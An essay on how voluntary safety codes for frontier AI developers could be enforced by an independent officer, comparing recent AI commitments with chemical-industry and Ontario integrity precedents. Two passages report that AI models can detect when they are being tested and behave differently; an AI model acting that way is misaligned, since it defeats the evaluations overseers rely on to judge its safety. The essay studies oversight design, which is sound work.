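# Enforcing voluntary codes of conduct for frontier AI developers through independent officers

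## Which codes have frontier AI developers accepted, and who enforces them now?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Since July 2023 most of them have accepted one or more voluntary codes, which are published sets of commitments that no law obliges them to adopt. The commitments mostly concern testing models for dangerous abilities, guarding them against theft, and telling governments or the public about the risks. A signatory is a company that has formally accepted a code. Companies have also endorsed codes, helped to draft them, or sent an executive to the launch, but none of these makes a company a signatory.

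In other fields, a code often has someone whose job is to police it. Britain's House of Commons has a Parliamentary Commissioner for Standards, who investigates members accused of breaking its code of conduct. The Groceries Code Adjudicator does similar work on how British supermarkets treat their suppliers. Such an independent officer is a named person with an office, outside the signatories' control, who advises on a code, investigates breaches and reports on them.

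Suppose a code requires outside testing before the release of any new model. A developer that has trained an existing model for another month may not know whether the result counts as new. It could ask the officer in confidence and get an answer before launch. If the developer skipped the test and an employee complained, the officer would examine the records and question staff to find out what happened. The officer would then publish a finding so that rivals, customers and governments could learn whether the company had followed the code.

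As of early December 2026, no voluntary code for frontier AI developers appears to provide for an independent officer to enforce it. The six most important codes differ a good deal in who accepted them and how much outside checking they involve, but none sets a penalty for a breach.

### The codes of 2023 and 2024

The first code came from the Biden White House. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the President and Vice President called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023 to press them on responsible innovation. In July, those four companies and Amazon, Inflection and Meta made a set of voluntary commitments. Eight more companies made matching commitments in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and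 Stability. The law firm Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) lists the main promises as internal and external testing before release, spending on cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders, labels for AI-generated content, and sharing information about risks. Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

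O'Brien and Miller quoted the White House as saying that the testing would be "carried out in part by independent experts". That wording let each company decide how much of the testing outsiders would do, who the experts were, and what to do if they objected. The companies also undertook to report flaws and risks publicly, but nobody had the job of checking those reports against what happened inside the companies, and a company that broke a commitment risked little more than embarrassment. O'Brien and Miller reported that the administration meant the commitments as a quick measure ahead of a longer push for legislation in Congress.

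On 30 October 2023 the leaders of the G7 countries issued eleven guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, which came out of talks known as the Hiroshima process. Governments wrote the text and companies did not sign it, so the term "signatory" hardly applies. Under the code, developers should find and reduce risks throughout a model's life, partly through independent external testing, and publish what their models can and cannot do. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies, opened a reporting scheme for the code. Companies answer a common questionnaire about their practices, and the OECD publishes the answers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon were among those that pledged to take part. The common questionnaire lets readers compare companies, but the companies write the answers themselves and nobody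 interviews their staff.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, went further on substance. Sixteen companies initially accepted them. The list was more international than the White House's, with Mistral of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea and Zhipu of China, and it also included Elon Musk's xAI. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable and describe how the company meant to stay below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard would keep it below the thresholds.

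That is probably the strongest promise in any of the six codes, and an awkward one to police, because each company draws its own thresholds. An officer would have to hold Anthropic to Anthropic's line and Samsung to Samsung's, and a company with lax thresholds could pass where a stricter rival failed. Nor did the signatories accept any common checker. They agreed to explain what part outsiders play in assessing their risks, if outsiders play any. Researchers and campaigners have since scored companies on how well they kept promises like these, but the scorers appointed themselves and work largely from what the companies publish. (The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary too, but it has a binding law behind it and so belongs in a different class.)

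### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The Accord of 29 September 2026 is the most specific of the six about who should check what. Its name follows an executive order issued the same day. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows. President Trump signed the one-page document along with six executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. An officer attached to the Accord would therefore have no authority over Microsoft, which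 had accepted both the 2023 commitments and the Seoul ones.

The signatories agreed to four layers of "controls and audits", whose wording appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026):

1. Each company runs internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models (roughly, what they can do and whether they behave as their makers intend) during training and deployment. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from breaking into computer systems.
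2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the company's board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and sees that the company deals with what they found.

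Each of these layers belongs to a single company. The people who run the controls and the people who check them are employees, and management can reassign or dismiss them. The board committee has more authority than any outside officer is likely to get, since a board can remove a chief executive, but its authority and responsibility are limited to its own company. If one signatory quietly cut its tests short, nobody in the four layers would be responsible for finding out on behalf of the other five or for telling them.

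The Accord's external auditor comes closest to an independent officer, but each company chooses its own, so six signatories could end up with six auditors using six methods. Business Standard notes that the Accord provides for neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. The auditor also checks only whether a company's controls operate as intended, which even weak controls can do. An independent officer would check whether the company had kept to the code.

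National Law Review finds the design promising but lists what the page leaves out: who qualifies as an independent auditor, what independence means, how auditors should test, what they must report, and whether the public ever sees the results. The Accord also lacks penalties, a supervising agency and any instruction to the board committee about what to do when an auditor finds something serious. The publication argues for the Accord on the grounds that banks and listed companies already have internal controls, outside testing and board oversight, and that rules about governance may stay useful longer than rules about how to build a model. This argument is reasonable, but the comparison makes the Accord look stronger than it is. Auditors of American listed companies work to common standards, and a public oversight board inspects the audit firms, while auditors of AI models do not yet have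 common standards or a body that inspects them.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", while Zuckerberg described it as a starting point for industry-wide standards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". According to the Accord's text, it may in time make sense to turn the steps into law.

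The Accord had no deadlines for its first two months. On 3 December 2026, the signatories met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It also "will aim" to have a board committee meet to review its compliance by then, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor, but not have a completed audit until long afterwards.

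The task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, is the closest thing the Accord has to a common overseer. It adopted its charter on 15 October 2026 and has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle rapid AI development. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that its first decision was to commission a study of AI risk from the President's science advisers, with "model control and accountability" as one of three subjects. So far the task force has met with the signatories and obtained dates from them, which is more than anyone did for the 2023 commitments. The Accord gives it no power to investigate a company or publish a finding against one. Trump has also said that he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but Hindustan Times did not report who would serve on it or how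 it would operate.

### Paris and Dumfries House

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that month, in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing done "where appropriate". The alerts would help an officer, who otherwise learns of problems only when somebody complains. But the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and a company that skipped a test could easily say that testing was not appropriate. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

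The Dumfries House Principles were launched on 4 December 2026. King Charles III had gathered AI executives at Dumfries House in Scotland that September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that works on transatlantic relations, then ran the confidential discussions that produced the text. The ten principles are broader than anything in the other codes. Under them, AI should serve people and the environment, its benefits and burdens should be shared fairly, and decisions to kill, convict or deny someone care or liberty should stay with humans.

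Reports differ on whether the companies signed. LBC's *Tech giants agree guiding principles for AI after roundtable with King* says that leading firms, including Nvidia, agreed on the principles. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) says that Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon helped draft them, that the BBC reported the companies had agreed to them, and that none had formally signed. Royal sources told PA that the companies showed voluntary support by helping with the drafting and attending the Buckingham Palace reception. The launch announcement in IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) includes supportive comments from the head of OpenAI for Countries but no list of signatories. On that evidence, the companies helped draft and endorsed the principles, but none has formally signed them.

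This matters less in practice than it might, because there is nothing yet to enforce. According to the launch announcement, the aim was "not to prescribe a regulatory system", and Freedom Bunker found no enforcement mechanism and no duty to report. One passage states that people who build dangerous capabilities without safeguards should be held accountable, but it does not name anyone to hold them accountable.

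### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the plan, that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. By early December no launch had been confirmed, though the working group had discussed well-known figures for its top posts.

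The companies modelled the new authority on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that makes rules for its members, sometimes under a government regulator. Asianet Newsable gives the most detailed list of what the new authority would do. The authority would write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents and support outside organisations that test models before release. It would also set qualifications for independent auditors and define how companies' voluntary safety commitments should work in practice.

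Several of these functions would fill gaps in the Accord. A shared list of qualifications would define who counts as an independent auditor, and a shared interpretation of the commitments would make it possible to say that a company had broken one. Interpreting the commitments resembles an officer's advice, but it would produce general guidance for every member. A company with a sensitive question about an unreleased model would still have nobody to ask in private. The working group is also split on whether the authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some members of the group think it has too few resources to test thoroughly.

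Membership is also unsettled. 李 (2026), in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, said that the first round of evaluations would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download. Their models could come under the standards later if they became capable enough. The authority would decide what counts as capable enough, and some people fear that this would let the three companies already inside design a new barrier to entry. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier industry group, doubted that such bodies solve much and said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding an organisation.

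The three companies first wanted a body under federal oversight, and the White House drafted an executive order. The draft failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. According to the Wallstreetcn report, it stalled because of public opposition from Zuckerberg and Huang. The White House then told the companies to find a consensus in the industry before the government became involved. Some company representatives still hope for a link with the government later.

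The loss of federal oversight matters because FINRA relies on government backing. American law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong to it, the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it, and it can fine a firm or expel it from the business. The AI companies' plan resembles FINRA in outline but so far lacks the features that make brokers obey it. Stan reports that the enforcement powers remain undefined. If a member filed a false incident report, it is not yet clear who would investigate, whether the member would have to hand over its records, or what the authority could do to it.

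## Do developers keep promises that nobody enforces?

An independent officer would have little to do if developers kept their promises without one. Researchers have tested whether they do most thoroughly for the 2023 White House commitments, and found public evidence that the companies had done about half of what they promised.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators using the commitments' own wording, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insiders who might steal its models. They scored all 16 signatories on each indicator, for a total of 480 scores. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. News reports and leaks did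 not count. Two researchers scored everything separately and agreed on 363 scores, and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion.

The average company scored 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had joined a year after the first group and had only five months to show results. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. The scores also varied a great deal from one commitment to another:

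| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Labelling AI-generated content | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Internal and external testing | 35% |
| Using AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 23% |

The top score, for labelling, overstates compliance because half of the companies made no audio or image models and most of those companies got the points automatically. The eight that did make such models averaged 83.9%, still the best result in the table.

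Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results, apparently because Palantir scores zero in one count and full marks in the other. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies published no adequate evidence that they protect their weights.

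The result for testing is probably more important, since testing is central to every later code. Six companies showed no testing that met the researchers' standard, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had covered all the risks named in the commitment. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, but that promise is easy to keep because reporting a model's abilities also helps to advertise it.

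Outsiders can't tell a broken promise from one that a company kept without disclosing it, so the 47% doesn't measure how many promises the companies broke. Only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything. A company with excellent defences against insider theft has good reason not to describe them, and it would score the same zero as a company with no defences.

The method can also give companies too much credit. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers credited any constructive step, even where a company's other conduct conflicted with it. They were stricter with Salesforce, which cited its rewards for people who find security flaws but did not say that the scheme covered its AI systems.

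An officer with inside access could settle many of these cases. To check the promise about weights, the officer could compare the list of staff allowed to access them with the access logs, and interview the security team. The officer could then announce that the company has a working programme without revealing how it works. An officer could also decide in advance what a vague phrase means. The White House text asks companies to "empower" their trust and safety teams, and the researchers had to invent their own test for this. They blamed such wording for many of their 117 initial disagreements.

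Inside access has limits too. Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, and that full access to weights and training logs does not solve this problem. An officer could establish that a company ran the tests it had promised, but might still be unsure how far to trust the results.

### Late frameworks and missing model cards

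The Seoul commitments allow a cleaner test, because each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025 and anyone can check whether it did. Sixteen companies signed originally, and four more joined later. In November 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reported that eight of the twenty had not kept the promise. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, keeps a public index called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which listed six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu of China, Mistral of France, Inflection of the United States, and the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi. METR listed IBM and Samsung separately. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. Adding those two to the six would account for the eight.

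Forty percent of the signatories missed a deadline that required only publishing a document, and they still hadn't published one nine months later. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, which train many of the most capable models, had all published frameworks. The law firm Freshfields noted that signatories also promised to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the commitments. A company that doesn't report on its progress therefore has less excuse under the Seoul text than under the White House one.

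Publishing a framework does not prove that a company follows it. Outsiders rely partly on model cards, in which developers describe how they built and tested a model. The best-known dispute over a model card concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google made available free to the public on 25 March 2025 and promoted as its most capable model yet, without publishing a card. According to the timeline in *Open Letter Background Information* by PauseAI, a group campaigning against Google's conduct, Google's head of product for Gemini explained on 3 April that the company considered the release "experimental".

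In April, Fortune (2025) reported that the missing model card appeared to break Google's White House commitment to publish reports on all major releases that advanced the state of the art. Google published a six-page card three weeks after the launch, which one AI governance expert called "meager" and "worrisome". In August, British lawmakers wrote to Google DeepMind calling the delay a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments and a breach of trust (Fortune, 2025). A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its public commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had checked the model. Google also said that the institute had received the model only after the March release.

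Google's defence depends on what counts as a release. If an experimental version is exempt, Google published the card early, while the model was still a preview. But anyone could use this version, which weakens the case for exempting it. OpenAI relied on a similar distinction that spring when it published no safety report for GPT-4.1. According to Fortune, it said that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because its reasoning models did better on many benchmarks, though it also promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable than the earlier GPT-4o. Both companies may have been sincere, but each interpreted its own promise, and nobody else had the authority to correct it. An officer could have decided before launch whether each promise applied.

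A developer can also rewrite a promise that has become inconvenient. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework so that it could relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the world could end up less safe.

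That argument has some merit, and a company that openly amends its framework has not broken that framework. But both changes made a company's safeguards depend more on what its rivals do, and a code is supposed to reduce that dependence. In Seoul, both companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds. The changes raise the question of whether the new frameworks are consistent with that promise, and nobody has the job of deciding it.

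### The chemical industry's experiment

Wang and colleagues scored only AI companies that had signed the commitments, so without a comparison group we cannot tell whether the commitments changed what those companies did. The chemical industry offers a better test, because well over a hundred American firms adopted a voluntary code, many more did not, and federal law required both groups to report their pollution.

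The code, called Responsible Care, dates from October 1989. Five years earlier, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade group, made the code a condition of membership. Its roughly 180 member firms accepted ten principles and more than 100 management practices. The code set no targets for pollution. Members had to keep reducing waste, but they could decide how much and by what means, so a programme to use less office paper might have qualified. The Seoul commitments similarly let companies set their own thresholds.

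Members assessed their own progress each year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. No outsider had to verify the report. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a firm that persistently ignored the code, but it never did during the programme's first decade.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members with non-members across about 1,500 chemical firms and 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They took each plant's emissions from the government's Toxics Release Inventory and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. To compare firms doing similar work, they estimated how much a plant of a given size and branch of the industry would normally emit, then measured how far each plant was above or below that estimate.

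King and Lenox found that firms were more likely to belong to Responsible Care if they had high emissions for their branch of the industry or were in a dirtier branch. They also found that members cleaned up more slowly than non-members. This second finding is weaker, because the gap was no longer statistically significant when they used a model that removes lasting differences between firms. Such a model relies mainly on data from the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. The safest reading is that the code did not make members improve faster and may have slowed their improvement.

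Total toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over those years. Without figures for firms outside the programme, King and Lenox could easily have mistaken this for proof that the code worked. They warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI is currently one of them, since no public register records how well each developer guards its weights or how thoroughly it tests its models.

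### Why poor performers join

Economists call the first of these findings adverse selection, meaning that a scheme attracts the firms its organisers least want. A polluting firm gains more from a respectable badge than a clean firm does, because it has more to fear from lawsuits, campaigners and regulators. If the scheme does not screen applicants or check on members, firms can get the badge with little effort. Outsiders then cannot tell good members from bad ones, an effect King and Lenox compare to a smoke screen.

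Free riding is a related problem. All chemical firms benefit when the industry's reputation improves, whether or not they helped pay for it. A firm can therefore stay out and let others pay, or join and skip the expensive parts. Each firm may reason that its own effort will make little difference to the industry's reputation, and if enough firms think this way, the code achieves little.

There is little evidence so far that the worst AI developers rushed to sign codes. Wang and colleagues gave the first seven White House signatories an average score of 69%, against 44.6% for the eight that joined two months later. They suspected that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. These scores do not rule out adverse selection, because nobody has scored similar companies that never signed. Free riding looks like the more immediate danger. A developer that delays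 a launch to finish its tests bears the whole burden of the delay, while every developer benefits if the public comes to trust AI.

### Later studies and outside certification

Firms choose whether to join a code, which makes its effect hard to isolate. If the firms that joined Responsible Care were those that found pollution hardest to cut, the code might have helped them and still looked useless. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this by looking at each firm's other plants. Suppose local pressure over a plant in New Jersey leads Dow Chemical to join the programme. Dow's plant in Louisiana then becomes a member too, for reasons unrelated to its own pollution, so comparing it with plants outside the programme is fairer.

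Using such cases, they first found that membership did not reduce pollution on average. In some versions of the analysis, it raised air pollution relative to a plant's workforce by 7 to 9%. Their final analysis, of 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, while pollution across all the plants was falling by 4% a year.

These estimates depend heavily on the method. In the earlier analysis, raw air pollution relative to workforce fell by 11.8% a year among members and 2.6% among non-members, which makes the programme look successful. The adjusted result assumes that a company which learns to run one plant more cleanly does not apply the lesson at its others. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tested that assumption statistically, but it is a strong one, and I would not rely on the exact size of the increase. Still, two teams using different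 methods found no evidence that the programme reduced pollution.

By October 2002 the industry had responded to the criticism by replacing the old codes with a new management system and adding a security programme with outside verification (Duke Chronicle, 2002). From 2005 all members had to get third-party certification of their compliance with Responsible Care. King approved of this kind of reform, writing in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance, and that effective ones also rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

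Certification on its own seems to have achieved little. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on members' emissions compared with other plants'. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years.

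This counts against the view that outside checking is enough to make a code work. One likely explanation is that a certifier can only check what a code requires, and a firm can have excellent procedures for managing pollution without polluting less. The external auditors in the White House Accord could face the same problem. An officer would need a code with definite requirements and would have to examine the company's conduct as well as its procedures.

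### What a code can do without enforcement

Defenders of voluntary codes argue that they can change behaviour without punishment. Companies that meet to discuss a code learn from each other, their managers come to see certain practices as normal, and they don't want to be seen falling behind their rivals. A code can also let companies practise what a law may later require.

The best evidence for this view comes from a study of accidents at 2,963 chemical plants between 1988 and 2001. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69.3%. Matching members with similar non-members reduced the estimate to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The size of the benefit is therefore uncertain, but even the lower figure implied savings of $180 million a year.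 The benefit appeared in years when members did not need outside certification.

Self-interest may explain why the same code reduced accidents but not pollution, though the researchers' figures cannot settle this. An explosion destroys a company's own plant and may kill its own workers, so firms had a selfish reason to adopt good advice about preventing one, whereas neighbours bear much of the harm from routine emissions. If that is right, AI developers will probably be quick to share methods for preventing outages or the theft of their models, and slower to accept expensive tests for dangers that would fall mostly on other people.

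A code may also help an industry without making it cleaner. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical firm hurt other firms more after a major industry crisis, and less once Responsible Care existed. Members could reasonably count this as a success, but it benefits the public only if the industry had earned the extra trust, and the pollution studies give reason to doubt that.

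Some of the AI evidence also supports defenders of voluntary codes. Twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories published frameworks although nobody could penalise them for failing to. The Frontier Model Forum has issued technical reports on implementing such frameworks, and its members scored best on the White House commitments. Anthropic keeps a public page that matches each of its voluntary commitments to what it has done, a practice that Wang and colleagues recommend to other developers. This evidence doesn't prove that the codes caused the improvement, but it is what one would expect if good practices were spreading.

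The argument about preparing for law is plausible but harder to test. A company that already has a framework and a testing team should find a new law easier to obey. It is less certain that the company would accept a stricter law than the one it had prepared for. The American chemical association was founded to protect its members from harmful regulation, and it remained strongly committed to that aim while it ran Responsible Care.

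## Why should the officer give confidential advice, and can the same person investigate?

An officer who only investigated would have taken up the disputes over Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 after the public had begun using the models. The officer can act earlier through confidential advice, which they give to a company or an employee before a decision and do not publish without the recipient's consent.

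Companies and employees would want different things from confidential advice. A company would usually ask whether something it plans to do would break the code, such as skipping outside tests on a model that only its own staff will use. It would want assurance that nobody will later accuse it of a breach for doing what the officer said it could do. An employee would more often ask whether a worry is serious, and may need protection from the company. For example, an engineer who notices that a model behaves better when it seems to detect a test may not know whether colleagues have already looked into it, whether the code covers it, or whether describing it to an outsider would break her employment contract.

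### Ontario's Integrity Commissioner

In Ontario, Canada, one official both advises politicians and investigates them. Under the Government of Ontario's *Members' Integrity Act, 1994* (1994), any member of the provincial legislature may ask the Integrity Commissioner in writing about their own obligations. The commissioner can make inquiries before replying, and must reply in writing with an opinion and recommendations. The reply stays confidential unless the member releases it or consents to its release.

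If a member publishes only part of the reply, the commissioner may release all of it. The legislature added this rule in 2010. The commissioner at the time told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that her office had asked for the change and that commissioners should be free to correct misinformation. An AI officer would need the same freedom, because a developer could otherwise announce that the officer had approved a release and leave out the conditions.

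The advice also protects members who follow it. Suppose the commissioner tells a member that she may accept an invitation, another member complains, and the commissioner then concludes that accepting it broke the rules. If the member followed the recommendations and had first disclosed in writing all the relevant facts she knew, the commissioner must explain this in the report, and the law then treats the breach as never having happened. This protection is called a safe harbour.

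Members often ask for advice. They made 399 requests in the year to March 2026, or roughly three per member, up from 345 the year before, according to the Office of the Integrity Commissioner of Ontario's *Annual Report 2025–2026* (2026). The largest group, 138 requests, concerned letters of support for constituents, and 96 concerned gifts.

The office publishes anonymous summaries of some answers so that other members can learn from them. One member could accept a $75 ticket to a charity's anniversary dinner, where she was to speak. Another had to decline a ticket to a charity gala because it came from a business that lobbied her ministry. The office changes the genders at random to hide who asked. An AI officer would find it harder to hide this, since only six companies signed the White House Accord and a question about an unusual new model might identify one of them.

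The commissioner opened one inquiry that same year. It combined two requests about the labour minister's choice of applicants for a training fund, and it was still open when the year ended. She had refused an earlier request to investigate Premier Doug Ford and three other politicians over a landfill's exemption from environmental assessment, because the request did not contain enough evidence.

The rules on complaints also keep the number of inquiries down, so a low number doesn't show that the 399 pieces of advice prevented many breaches. Only another member can complain about a member, although the cabinet can refer one of its own ministers. According to the Office of the Integrity Commissioner of Ontario's *Section 30 Inquiry Procedure*, the complaining member must set out the grounds in an affidavit and give a copy to the Speaker, who then puts the complaint before the legislature. Members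 of the public, political staff and the commissioner cannot start an inquiry. Under the same rules, an AI officer could not investigate a developer such as OpenAI until a competitor such as Google filed a public complaint against it.

The same office also oversees lobbyists, who asked for advice far less often than politicians did. With 3,807 lobbyists active, it gave them 75 advisory opinions and concluded 23 investigations. One likely reason for the difference is that every legislator must meet the commissioner each year to review their finances and obligations, and the commissioner reports that they bring questions. A voluntary code could require a similar annual meeting with each signatory at little cost.

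When the commissioner finds a breach, she can recommend a reprimand, a suspension, the loss of the member's seat or no penalty. The legislature must respond within 30 days, but it can only accept or reject her recommendation. It cannot impose a harsher penalty or punish a member if she recommends no penalty. Her reports on complaints by members go before the legislature. Her annual report may summarise advice but must not identify anyone.

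### Judging conduct the officer approved

A company has the most reason to seek advice from the officer who would investigate it, because that advice will count if a rival or employee later complains. An adviser with no say over breaches would add little to what the company's lawyers already provide. The officer also learns from companies' questions which parts of the code they find unclear. Britain's independent adviser on ministers' conduct both advises and investigates.

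An officer who both advises and investigates may have to judge conduct that he or she approved. If the officer had told a developer that it could skip a test, he or she might be slow to find that the test would have caught a serious fault, because that would mean admitting a mistake. Some companies might also withhold awkward facts from an adviser who could later investigate them. Others might ask a narrow question, get a favourable answer and use it to defend conduct that the officer never considered.

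Ontario's safe harbour deals with part of this problem. The member does not suffer for the commissioner's mistake, so the commissioner can admit it without treating the member unfairly. The commissioner must also acknowledge in the report that the member followed the advice. But the commissioner still decides whether the advice was mistaken.

The protection would also need to change to suit an AI company. In Ontario it depends on the facts "known to the member", which works well when one politician knows who offered her a ticket. A developer's knowledge is spread across hundreds or thousands of people, and those who write to the officer may not know what the safety team found last week. A developer that ran fewer tests would also have fewer bad results to disclose, so the same wording could reward developers for testing less. The code should therefore list the tests a company must run before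 asking for advice, and make a senior executive responsible for collecting the results.

What is known about a model can change after the officer has given advice. If users discover a month after launch that a model can help them make a biological weapon, the company should keep its protection for the launch but should not be able to rely on the old advice to leave the model online. The officer would need to be able to withdraw advice without punishing the company for what it did while the advice was in force.

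Companies would be less afraid to speak openly if one team gave advice and another investigated, with neither able to read the other's files without permission. The investigators would also not have approved the conduct they were examining. However, the officer would still be in charge of both teams, and a small office might struggle to hire enough people who understand frontier models to fill even one. Advisers could also learn of a serious breach and be unable to tell the investigators. The code would therefore have to state which dangers override confidentiality, and companies would need to know this before they asked for advice.

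Another remedy is recusal, where the officer steps aside and a deputy or outsider takes the case. This works if it is rare. If AI companies asked for advice as often as Ontario's politicians do, the officer would have advised on much of the conduct that led to complaints, and would often have to step aside. A company could also ask for advice just to disqualify an officer it considered strict. Recusal makes more sense for disputes about the advice itself, such as whether the company disclosed everything it knew. The substitute would have to honour the officer's written advice, because otherwise companies could not rely on the safe harbour.

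Many universities and large companies separate the roles completely by employing an organisational ombudsman. This person listens to staff in confidence, explains their options and may warn managers about a pattern of problems without naming anyone. Ombudsmen do not formally investigate, and by professional custom they keep no records that identify the people who consult them. Staff can therefore speak more freely to an ombudsman than to an investigator. But an ombudsman cannot promise a company that its plan complies with the code, because someone else will decide that.

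The best arrangement is probably different for advice to companies and advice to employees. The officer can both advise companies and investigate if the advice is in writing, carries a safe harbour and comes from separate staff, and if a substitute handles disputes about it. An ombudsman attached to the office would serve employees better, and could help them take a complaint to the investigators if they chose to.

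### Advice for employees

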